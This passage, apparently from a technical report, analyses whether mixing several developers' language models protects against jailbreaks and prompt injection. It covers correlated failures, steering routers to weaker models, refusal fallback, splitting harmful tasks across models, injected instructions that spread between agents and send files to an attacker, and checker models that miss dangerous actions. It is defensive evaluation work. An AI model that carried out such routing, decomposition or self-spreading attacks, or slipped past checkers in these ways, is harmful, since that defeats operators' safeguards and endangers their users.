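Both missile-defense experiments used random inputs, which is reasonable for a program that reads radar signals, but attackers choose their inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program's failure rate depends on its environment, so testers cannot measure it with one mix of inputs and assume it holds for another.

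If two of the three programs in a group share the circle mistake, the group fails on about 419 in a million random inputs, or one in 2,400. Someone who knows about the mistake can make the group fail every time by supplying a triangle that triggers it.

The same happens, to a lesser degree, with the weak and strong jailbreaks in the earlier example. On the full set of attacks, each model fails 10% of the time and both fail 3.25% of the time. If attackers stop using the weak attacks, each model's rate rises to 55% and the joint rate to 30%. The joint rate rises by a larger factor because most attacks that beat both models are strong ones. A test set with many weak attacks therefore makes a second model look more useful than it would be against a competent attacker.

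Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest treating a measurement made with a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the safeguards are. An operator who finds a low joint failure rate on a public collection of old jailbreaks would therefore still need to test with stronger attacks.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison of errors across companies concerns exam-style questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took models' answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If the models chose among the wrong answers at random, they would sometimes agree by chance. In fact they agreed much more often:

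| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. On HuggingFace, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

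The figures are a reason for caution about pairing the two best models on the market, but an operator can't use them as joint failure rates for jailbreaks. Choosing the wrong answer to a chemistry question is different from failing to refuse a request. Kim and colleagues also looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so the 60% is how often their wrong answers matched, not how often both models failed. An operator needs the second rate, because if a jailbreak works on both models, it hardly matters whether their harmful answers match.

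A year later, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of them a co-author of Kim's, challenged this kind of finding in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, on an exam with equal numbers of both. Each gets 30% wrong overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole exam, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. If their errors are instead independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones, both are wrong on 13%. A researcher would see excess agreement in this case only if they ignored difficulty.

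Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Adding other companies' models made the similarity visible again. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the HuggingFace models show some real similarity, which follows their developers and model families, but that the Helm data are inconclusive.

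The joint failure rate doesn't depend on the baseline. If 4% of attacks succeed against both models, an attacker can use those attacks whether the cause is shared training or the strength of the attacks. The cause matters when the operator tries to lower the rate. Replacing one model with a model from another family should help if the two fail together because they are related. It will probably do little if some attacks are strong against nearly every model, in which case the operator needs a better model or an additional safeguard.

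### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study is the closest study of independence under attack. They studied seven safeguards around a single model, so their figures are little help in estimating how often models such as Claude and Gemini fail together, but their methods could be used to measure this.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

| Quantity | How a tester measures it | Where it matters in a mixed deployment |
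|---|---|---|
| The same harmful goals are reachable | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it | When an attacker can approach each model in turn |
| The same prompt defeats both | Send identical prompts to both safeguards | When both models see the same request |
| The whole system fails | Attack the assembled system | In any system that the operator actually runs |

The formula for joint failure applies only to the second.

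The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. The safeguards were:

- a filter for improbable-looking text
- a simpler check for unusual characters and words
- a guard model
- two detectors that read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that slightly scrambles the request several times and takes the majority response

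The main attack was an automated search that recombined ready-made sentences around each of 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard and against the model with no safeguard.

#### The same goals

Before comparing safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the correlation between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. It was 0.62. At the attack's success rate of 74%, two runs both succeed on about 67% of requests, compared with 55% if they were independent. This null correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. A tester can conclude that two safeguards share a weakness only if the correlation between them exceeds it.

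No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the null correlation of 0.62. Excluding the guard model, the 15 pairs had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the null, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the null ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Someone who hadn't measured the null could easily have taken a correlation of 0.6 as proof that two safeguards share a blind spot. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

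Pairs that included the guard model had correlations close to zero, mostly because the guard blocked nearly everything, which left almost no failures to compare. These correlations are therefore weak evidence of diversity.

#### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed then sent 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The text filter and the early-layer detector had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked a single prompt, although that figure alone could look like evidence of identical weaknesses. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the model's own reply to at least 770 of the 800 prompts. They discovered this only because they had also tested the unprotected model on the same prompts, and they recommend that everyone do so.

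A safeguard that blocks many attacks may still add little protection. In a repeat of the test on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the middle-layer detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that such a detector blocks 64% of attacks.

#### The whole system

Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, slightly fewer than the 65% that the best of them let through alone. In separate tests, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests. The combined system let through more than that because the safeguards interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs as assembled systems, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

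The guard model provided most of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It provided almost none against a second attack, which had a much smaller search budget and used a language model to read each reply and rewrite its prompt. That attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard and 22% against the unprotected model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the searches against safeguards started from prompts that the unprotected search had already found. The guard probably recognized the first attack's stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the second attack disguised the request itself.

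An operator who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard and expected it to stop nearly everything. Similarly, two developers' models may rarely fail together on one kind of attack but often do so on another.

#### Harmless requests

The safeguards also blocked a great many harmless requests, and once again the separate tests were too optimistic:

| Harmless requests refused | 100 prompts matched to the harmful ones | 400 prompts from another benchmark |
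|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Strictest single safeguard | 39% | 86% |
| Predicted from the seven separately | 60% | 90% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

In the first set, the full system refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. Models from two developers would interact this way only if one received the other's output or an altered request, but an operator can't rule out such an interaction without testing the whole system.

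On Llama-2, none of 300 attacks got through all seven safeguards. The system also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so the result is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two small, old models and single-message attacks. They found that strong defenses are the hardest to study. The unprotected Llama-2 failed on only about 15% of requests, and the three estimates of the null correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two of the three runs, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the null, but that changed with the third run. An operator comparing two of today's best models will probably have even fewer failures to work with.

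### A test for two developers' models

An operator can adapt this design to a pair of models. In the basic test, the operator sends the same attacks, unchanged, to both models as deployed and counts how many beat both. The attacks should come from at least two methods, such as an automated search and human testers, with results reported separately for each. Testing with attacks developed on only one of the models measures a transfer rate, but not how often both models fail on a general mix of attacks.

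The operator also needs a null. For two developers' models, the simplest is to send every attack to A a second time and check whether B's failures differ from A's by more than A's two runs differ from each other. With the earlier figures for A and B and an invented result for the rerun:

| 1,000 attacks | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| A and a second run of A | 70 | 10 |
| A and B | 40 | 20 |

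B's failures are clearly not independent of A's, but adding B protects better than running A a second time, since 40 attacks beat both A and B while 70 beat A twice. If about 70 attacks had beaten both A and B, the operator would have gained little from paying a second supplier.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls about the same answer. If the true joint failure rate is around 1%, such errors could easily outnumber the real joint failures. A person should therefore read every apparent joint failure and a sample of the attacks that seemed to beat only one model.

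The second part of the test is to attack the complete system, with its routing, filters and checks in place. Skilled testers who know how the system works should have a fixed amount of time to find an input that gets through. The operator should then send the system a few hundred ordinary requests from its own users and count the refusals. Adding up the two models' separate refusals could seriously underestimate this number.

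### How many attacks to test

The lower the joint failure rate an operator wants to demonstrate, the more attacks it has to run. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Attacks needed, with no joint failures |
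|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single joint failure raises the number needed for 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

Suppose two strong models each fail on 1% of attacks, and a tester sees no joint failures in 1,000 attempts. This result shows only that the joint failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.01%, so they could still fail together up to 30 times as often as that.

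Near-copies reduce the effective sample. If each template has m variants and the correlation between results within a template is r, then n attacks are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A thousand attacks made from 50 templates, with 20 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 95. That isn't enough to rule out a joint failure rate of even 3%.

Any attack that beats both models has to beat A, so the operator can run a large test with fewer requests by sending all the attacks to A and only the successful ones to B. If A fails on 1% of 30,000 attacks, the operator sends only about 300 to B, and the test takes about 30,300 requests instead of 60,000. This method gives the joint failure rate but not B's overall failure rate, which the operator can estimate from a smaller random sample of the attacks.

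Testing can't practically establish very low joint failure rates, because ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million independent attacks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reached the same conclusion about life-critical software, and found that testing also cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at that level. An operator that has run 3,000 varied attacks without a joint failure can therefore claim a rate below 0.1% for attacks of those kinds, and shouldn't multiply the two models' failure rates to claim a lower one.

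## Dividing requests and agents among developers

A low joint failure rate helps when two models must both approve a request. Many mixed deployments instead divide the work between models, so an attacker only has to get a request to one that will answer it. The difficulty depends on whether requests are routed by a fixed rule, at random, by a classifier, or to another model after the first refuses.

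### Fixed assignment

Suppose an operator divides its accounts equally among three developers' models, and a jailbreak works on only one of the three. Each account always gets the same model. An attacker with one account has a one in three chance of having the vulnerable model, and retrying doesn't improve it. An attacker with n accounts has at least one on the vulnerable model with probability

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

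which is 87% for five accounts. Fixed assignment therefore protects an operator about as well as its sign-up process does. A bank that ties each account to a verified identity gets real protection from it, while a public chatbot that asks only for an email address gets hardly any.

An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need an account. Someone who emails the same hidden instructions to five employees, each with a one in three chance of having the vulnerable assistant, also has an 87% chance of reaching that assistant at least once.

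An operator can also assign models by task, with the safest model doing the most sensitive work, such as changing a customer's bank details. This is a good approach provided that outsiders can't choose the task. If a help desk sends billing questions to one model and technical questions to another, an attacker can choose the billing model by asking about a bill.

### Random choice for each request

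A router that picks a model at random for every request gives the attacker a new draw each time. If a share s of requests goes to the vulnerable model, and the jailbreak works there with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − sq)ⁿ

With one vulnerable model in three, this gives:

| Tries from one account | Fixed assignment, jailbreak always works | Random choice, jailbreak always works | Random choice, jailbreak works half the time |
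|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% | 84% |

With random routing, five tries give an attacker the same chance of reaching the vulnerable model as five accounts do with fixed assignment, and retrying is usually much easier than getting another account. Sending the vulnerable model less traffic doesn't help much either. If it gets 10% of requests, an attacker needs about 22 tries for a 90% chance of reaching it.

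Even a prompt injection can get several tries without further action by the attacker. Suppose an agent reopens a shared document every morning, and the router picks one of three models at random each time. If only one of the models is vulnerable to instructions hidden in the document, there is an 87% chance that the router will pick it at least once in five working days.

An operator can stop attackers from getting a new model on each retry by randomly assigning each account one model and keeping it. Assigning a model to each distinct request doesn't work, because the attacker can change a word and get another random draw.

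### Attacks that make a router more expensive

Most routers that use a trained classifier are meant to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, showed that a user can interfere with this choice. They used an automated search to find short strings of meaningless text that made a router rate almost any request as difficult.

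The researchers tested four open-source routers that work in different ways. When the search had access to the router's scores, the strings moved an average of 94% of the requests meant for the cheap model to the expensive one. Strings found on one router and tried on another moved an average of 70%. Telling the router that a question was difficult usually worked much less well. The strings rarely made the answers worse, since the language models mostly ignored them.

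Shafran and colleagues then tried 40 of these strings on commercial routers, without access to their workings:

| Router | Requests moved from the cheap model to the expensive one | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 79–91% | 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond, in its main test | 15–21% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | All of them, with 9 of the 40 strings | More than 8 times as high |

They left out a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to send everything to the same model regardless of its settings.

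These attacks raise the operator's bill or get a user better answers than they have paid for, but they don't jailbreak any model. If the expensive model is also better guarded, attaching such a string to a harmful request makes the request less likely to succeed.

The obvious defense is to filter out improbable-looking text. For one router, this caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. But when Shafran and colleagues made their search favor more natural text, the filter caught none at the same setting. They also suggest watching for users whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often, but note that an attacker could avoid detection by opening a new account for every request.

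### Steering a request to a less guarded model

For jailbreaks, the more worrying attack pushes a request the other way, to a model with weaker safeguards. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate threat from raising costs or degrading answers. They tested the same four open-source routers on 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 requests, each sent plainly and in four jailbreak styles. They set each router to send about half the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. On its own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

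| How the router decides | Harmful answers, router not attacked | Harmful answers, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Learned scores for each model and request | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 50.8% |

The weighted average explains these figures almost completely. Half of 10.4% plus half of 76% is 43%, close to what every router allowed without an attack. In the worst case, the attack sent 96% of prompts to Mixtral, which gives a weighted average of 73.5%. Attacking the router only changed which model received the prompt, and didn't make either model easier to jailbreak.

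The attack added at most 31 percentage points, but ordinary routing had added 30 to 35 compared with using GPT-4o for everything. For an operator in this position, having Mixtral in the pool is at least as much of a concern as someone manipulating the router. However, the researchers chose the even split, and a router in real use might send more or fewer harmful requests to the weaker model.

Steering requests to the weaker model was generally harder than steering them to the stronger one. Two of the three attacks on the language-model router slightly reduced the number of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding strange text tends to make a request look more complex, so the router sends it to the stronger model. Short requests in ordinary language were the easiest to redirect, while long role-play templates and gibberish strings were harder. Zhang and colleagues also cite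 a 2025 Adversa AI report that a brief phrase asking for a quick answer could push a harmful request to a cheaper, less secure model behind OpenAI's GPT-5. Routing among one developer's models can therefore have the same weakness.

RerouteGuard proposes a defense of the same name, a small classifier that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four normal ones, judges whether each pair is of the same kind, and takes a majority vote. It caught nearly all of the known attacks, wrongly flagged about 4% of difficult but genuine questions, and took about a hundredth of a second per request. When attackers redesigned their strings with full access to the routers and the detector, 26% to 32% of the strings got through.

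Those tests used ordinary questions, mostly with strings meant to raise costs, so they are weaker evidence about steering harmful requests. The detector also can't help when a router sends a harmful request to the weak model without any manipulation. Having the four routers vote didn't help, since the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The same strings fooled most of the routers, even though the routers were different.

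A simpler precaution is to include in the pool only models that the operator would trust to handle a harmful request alone. Even an attacker who fully controls the router can then at most reach the least guarded of several acceptable models.

### Fallback after a refusal

If the operator's software passes refused requests to another model, the attacker doesn't need to influence the router, because the software forwards each request until a model answers it.

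In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts. Splitting the prompts evenly at random between GPT-4o and Mixtral would raise that to 43%. Sending the prompts that one model refuses to the other would raise it to between 76% and 86.4%, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. The order of the models doesn't change this range, because if the stricter model comes last, the permissive one has usually answered already.

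Fallback also undermines limits on retries. An attacker normally has to resend a request to try other models, which gives the operator a chance to notice the refusals and block the account. With fallback, one request can reach every model, and the attacker may never see a refusal.

An operator can build this arrangement by accident. Shafran and colleagues describe cascades, which try models in order of price and stop at the first answer that a classifier rates as good enough. A classifier that scores answers on helpfulness would probably rate a refusal low, and the cascade would then send the request to the next model.

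Wanting a second opinion is reasonable, since models also refuse harmless requests. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose to avoid giving one should get an answer. The operator can send such cases to a person, or to a second model that is at least as strict about the harms that matter. In all other cases, a refusal should be final, and only technical failures should trigger a switch to another model.

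Even then, the second model needs adequate safeguards, because an attacker may be able to cause a technical failure, for example by sending a request so long that the first model times out. It also needs them in case the first developer withdraws its model and all the traffic moves to the second at once.

### Splitting a harmful task among models

An attacker with access to several models may not need a jailbreak. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless by itself with an easy part that is harmful. A capable model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model with looser safeguards will do the easy, harmful part.

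In one experiment, researchers tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote ordinary code, and Meta's Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 alone succeeded in about 3%, even when the researchers divided the task into the same two steps. The gain therefore came from combining the models, not just from splitting the task.

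The gain was smaller when the weaker model was fairly capable. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus. In another experiment, the weak model made up harmless tasks related to a hacking problem, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used those solutions as examples. This raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%.

A language model judged whether the code worked, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also criticises this line of research for using tasks that leading models would answer anyway or that people have to check by hand. The first criticism doesn't fit the coding experiment very well, because the Claude models nearly always refused the direct request.

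Low transfer rates don't protect against splitting a harmful task between models, because two models with no jailbreaks in common could still complete it together. Using a single developer doesn't prevent this attack either, since anyone can run a weak open-weight model at home and ask the operator's strong model for the difficult part. Mixing developers mainly makes the attack more convenient, unless the operator's weaker model can reach files or tools that the attacker's own model can't.

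Mixing can also make such an attack harder to spot. A developer that monitors an account for suspicious combinations of requests sees only the requests sent to its own model. If a router sends three steps of a task to three companies, each company sees only one step. The operator can see all three and can keep one log across all its suppliers.

That log works only if the operator knows which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who spread the steps over accounts that a service can't connect. They built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of functionality. They tested ten monitoring policies, which were allowed to block no more than 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either missed attacks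 or blocked too much. On kinds of task that were new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all by the second.

An attacker whose only feedback was which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan. Sun and colleagues also prove that even an ideal monitor can't both keep false blocks low and stop an attacker who retries freely, unless it has another source of evidence or control. Their suggestions include reliable links between identities and a cost for opening new ones, both of which would also make fixed assignment more effective.

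### Agents that read one another's messages

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to send something to every model the attack reaches. When agents read one another's messages or files, a compromised agent can pass the attack on. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, R, which here is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises. The attack can keep growing if R is above 1 and enough clean agents remain, and it dies out if R is below 1.

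Suppose R is the number when every agent runs the same model, and the operator then divides the agents equally among k developers. Multiplying R by the attack's reach at a transfer rate of t gives the new reproduction number:

R in the mix = R(1 + (k − 1)t) ÷ k

With R = 2 and three developers, this is 0.93 at a transfer rate of 0.2, so the attack dies out. At a transfer rate of 0.5 it is 1.33, and the attack spreads. Even at 0.93, an attack that starts with one agent compromises an average of 15, including the first, before it dies out.

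The formula assumes that:

- agents contact the different models in proportion to their numbers
- transfer rates are the same between every pair of models
- an agent on any model passes the attack on as readily as any other
- every contact with another developer's model is a fresh chance for the attack to transfer

In real organisations, an agent's contacts are often not spread evenly across developers. If each department uses one developer, most of an agent's messages go to agents with the same model. If this is true of 80% of contacts, with R = 2 and t = 0.2, the reproduction number is 2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.68. This is above 1, so the attack spreads even though the company as a whole uses three developers equally.

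The assumption about fresh chances matters even more. If the text of the attack stays the same, it may work on a given model nearly every time or hardly ever. An attack that has already beaten two of the three models can then pass freely between them. With R = 2, and assuming that the other two models' weaknesses are independent, attacks divide up like this:

| Models the attack works on | R in the mix | Share of attacks at t = 0.2 | Share of attacks at t = 0.5 |
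|---|---|---|---|
| Only the source | 0.67 | 64% | 25% |
| Two | 1.33 | 32% | 50% |
| All three | 2.00 | 4% | 25% |

At a transfer rate of 0.2, the average is still below 1, at 0.93, but 36% of attacks can spread. An attacker who can test attacks beforehand will pick one of those. An operator should therefore check how many attacks beat two or more of its models, not only whether the average is below 1.

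### What experiments on spreading attacks have found

The best measurements of R come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates office workers and friends who each have a private AI assistant. The assistants never talk to each other, but their users exchange files. An attacker hides instructions in one file. An assistant that reads it may save the instructions in its memory and copy them into the next document it writes. In the main experiments, the instructions also made assistants send new documents to the attacker's server, which reinserted a clean copy of the attack into them.

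In simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant compromised early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others. All the assistants in a run used the same model, so this range can stand in for R. The mixing formula then gives the highest transfer rate at which an average attack would die out:

| R with one model | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
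| 2.1 | None | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Two developers would be enough at the lower end even with fairly high transfer, but not at the upper end, even if no attacks transferred. Attacks found on the strongest model in Gray Swan's Arena worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, transfer rates that would be too high for any mix in the bottom row. The comparison is rough because those were different attacks on different agents.

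In smaller groups, one poisoned file planted the attacker's goal in 38% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the researchers developed a separate attack for each model, using 4,002 test runs to find the one for Luna, so the experiments don't measure whether an attack developed for one model works on another. An attacker targeting an office that uses several models would need either one text that worked on more than one of them or a document containing several attacks.

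About 53% of the compromised assistants did not pass the attack on, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others read. An operator that can use its most resistant model for only some agents should probably give it to those whose output many others read.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied agents that message each other directly. They used an automated search to develop messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the message on. They developed the action messages on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and tried them on other models. The messages usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, so replacing Haiku with another Anthropic model gave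 better protection against these messages than replacing it with either of the other developers' models.

Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that an idea would be less likely to survive intact in a more varied group of agents, but they didn't test this. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), an attack on undefended agents reached the entire population with each of four small open models that read images. Mixing models might work better there because image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. None of these experiments put different developers' models in the same population, so their results can be used in the mixing formula but don't test it.

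A transfer rate measured with an outsider's attacks could also underestimate how often attacks transfer when they come from a fellow agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to accept a message when they believed it came through a social network. An agent that trusts its teammates may accept a message from one of them that it would refuse from a stranger, so the operator should measure transfer with messages from another agent.

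Some defenses cost less than adding a second supplier. In the same experiments, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even of new messages the researchers developed to defeat it. Warned agents often persuaded compromised ones to delete the attack from their files. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) expresses less confidence in such instructions because an attacker can try to override them with other text. It reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and that four controls outside the prompt cut the success rate across all tested injection types to 4.2%.

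To counter attacks that depend on an outside server, an operator can also restrict which addresses its agents contact. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a version of the attack that used no server still spread, but one poisoned file fully compromised only 21% of assistants on the single model tested. Clearing the agents' memories isn't enough to end an outbreak, because the infected files remain. One file was still compromising new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

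## Having one developer's model check another's

When requests are divided among developers' models, an attacker has to beat only one model. If a second model must approve the first one's work, the attacker has to beat both, so attacks that work on both matter most. In the earlier example, models A and B both failed on 40 of 1,000 attacks.

The figure of 40 is only a rough guide, because checking is a different task from answering. A model that refuses to write a phishing email may still approve one that another model has described as staff training. It may also recognise an answer as harmful even if a jailbreak could have made it write that answer. An operator should therefore measure the second model's failures as a checker, using the instructions it will have in deployment.

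### What the checker reads

Take a travel company whose assistant reads customers' emails, answers questions and issues refunds. A second developer's model could check its work at several points:

| Type of check | What the checker reads | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the input | The customer's email | Harm that appears only in the reply |
| Reviewing the output | The draft reply, perhaps with the email | Harmful content in code, or a reply written to persuade the checker |
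| Approving an action | The proposed refund | An ordinary-looking refund that nobody requested |

The company can also put several checkers at any of these points and let them vote.

If the checker reads the email, instructions hidden there can mislead both the checker and the assistant. If it reads only the proposed refund, most of the attacker's text never reaches it, but it can't tell whether the customer asked for a refund. A sensible compromise for agents is to show the checker the user's request and the proposed action, but not the emails and web pages the agent has read. This does little against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Prompt injection can also still succeed, because the attacker may influence the wording of the action, such as the reason given for a refund. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, warns that an attacker who controls this text can use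 it to target the checker.

### Voting arithmetic

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. If one veto is enough to block a request, an attack gets through only when all three miss it:

missed attacks = 0.1³ = 0.1%

wrongly blocked requests = 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

If blocking takes a majority, an attack gets through when at least two checkers miss it:

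missed attacks = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

wrongly blocked requests = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

On a day with 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests, a single checker would miss ten attacks and block 2,000 harmless requests. Majority voting would miss about three attacks and block about 120 harmless requests. The one-veto rule would miss only about one attack every ten days, but it would block nearly 5,900 harmless requests a day. That may be acceptable for large payments, where staff can review each blocked request, but probably not for a public chatbot.

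Correlated errors weaken both rules. Recall the mix of attacks in which nine in ten are weak and one in ten is strong. If each checker misses 5% of the weak ones and 55% of the strong ones, it still misses 10% overall, but the results for three checkers change:

| Missed attacks | One checker | Majority needed to block | One veto enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
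| Mix of weak and strong attacks | 10% | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| Strong attacks only | 55% | 57% | 17% |

With the mixed attacks, the one-veto rule misses 17 times as many as it would if the checkers failed independently. Against strong attacks alone, majority voting does slightly worse than one checker, because each checker is wrong more than half the time and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If the three checkers always failed together, they would miss 10% of attacks under either rule.

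Correlation does have the advantage that the one-veto rule blocks fewer harmless requests. If the same harmless requests tend to confuse all three checkers, the rule blocks less than 5.9% of all harmless requests, and only 2% if the checkers always agree.

A checker's advertised miss rate can also be too low, because a checker that reviews outputs adds protection only against attacks that have already beaten the main model. If 10% of attacks are strong, and both models fail on 5% of weak attacks and 55% of strong ones, the checker's overall miss rate is 10%. But 55% of the attacks that beat the main model are strong, so the checker would miss 32.5% of the attacks that beat the main model, assuming the two models' failures are otherwise independent.

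Buying checkers from three companies doesn't remove errors that come from the operator's own instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models of any size still judges work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If the travel company's policy never mentions refunds to a new bank account, all three checkers may approve such a refund.

### How often checkers miss the same dangerous actions

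Yang's October 2026 study measures these overlaps for models that approve agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checkers were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. They were given each action but not the conversation behind it. Yang also tested a set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in an action's text without using a language model.

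The table counts an action as missed unless the checker blocked it. The expected figures come from multiplying each pair's separate miss rates:

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 8 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 15 | 52 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 12 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 6 | 27 |
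| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 11 | 32 |
| Fixed rules and Claude Haiku | 11 | 14 |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 8 | 7 |

Both models in every pair missed at least three times as many of the same actions as would be expected if their misses were independent, whether or not they came from the same developer. All three Claude models missed the same 32 actions, when fewer than two would be expected by chance.

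A second checker still helped. Haiku alone missed 76 actions. Adding Opus, from the same developer, reduced this to 35, and adding GPT-5.5 instead reduced it to 31. The small gain from changing developers may not be real, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run under different conditions. When Yang tested a DeepSeek model with better records, it overlapped with the other checkers about as much as models from one developer overlapped with each other. Yang concludes that using different vendors had no clear advantage.

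Adding the fixed rules to Haiku reduced its misses to 14, a far larger improvement than either language model gave. The rules are a very different kind of checker, and their errors were almost uncorrelated with the models' errors. But they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, mainly cloud systems. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that none of them matches. Nobody in this study adapted attacks to the checkers, so the rules would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

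Some checkers can approve an action, block it, or send it to a person. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. If reviewers stop all 47, 1.4% of the dangerous actions get through, but if nobody reviews them, 9.8% do. An operator without reviewers should therefore block any action the checker would send to a person, and count the extra false refusals that result.

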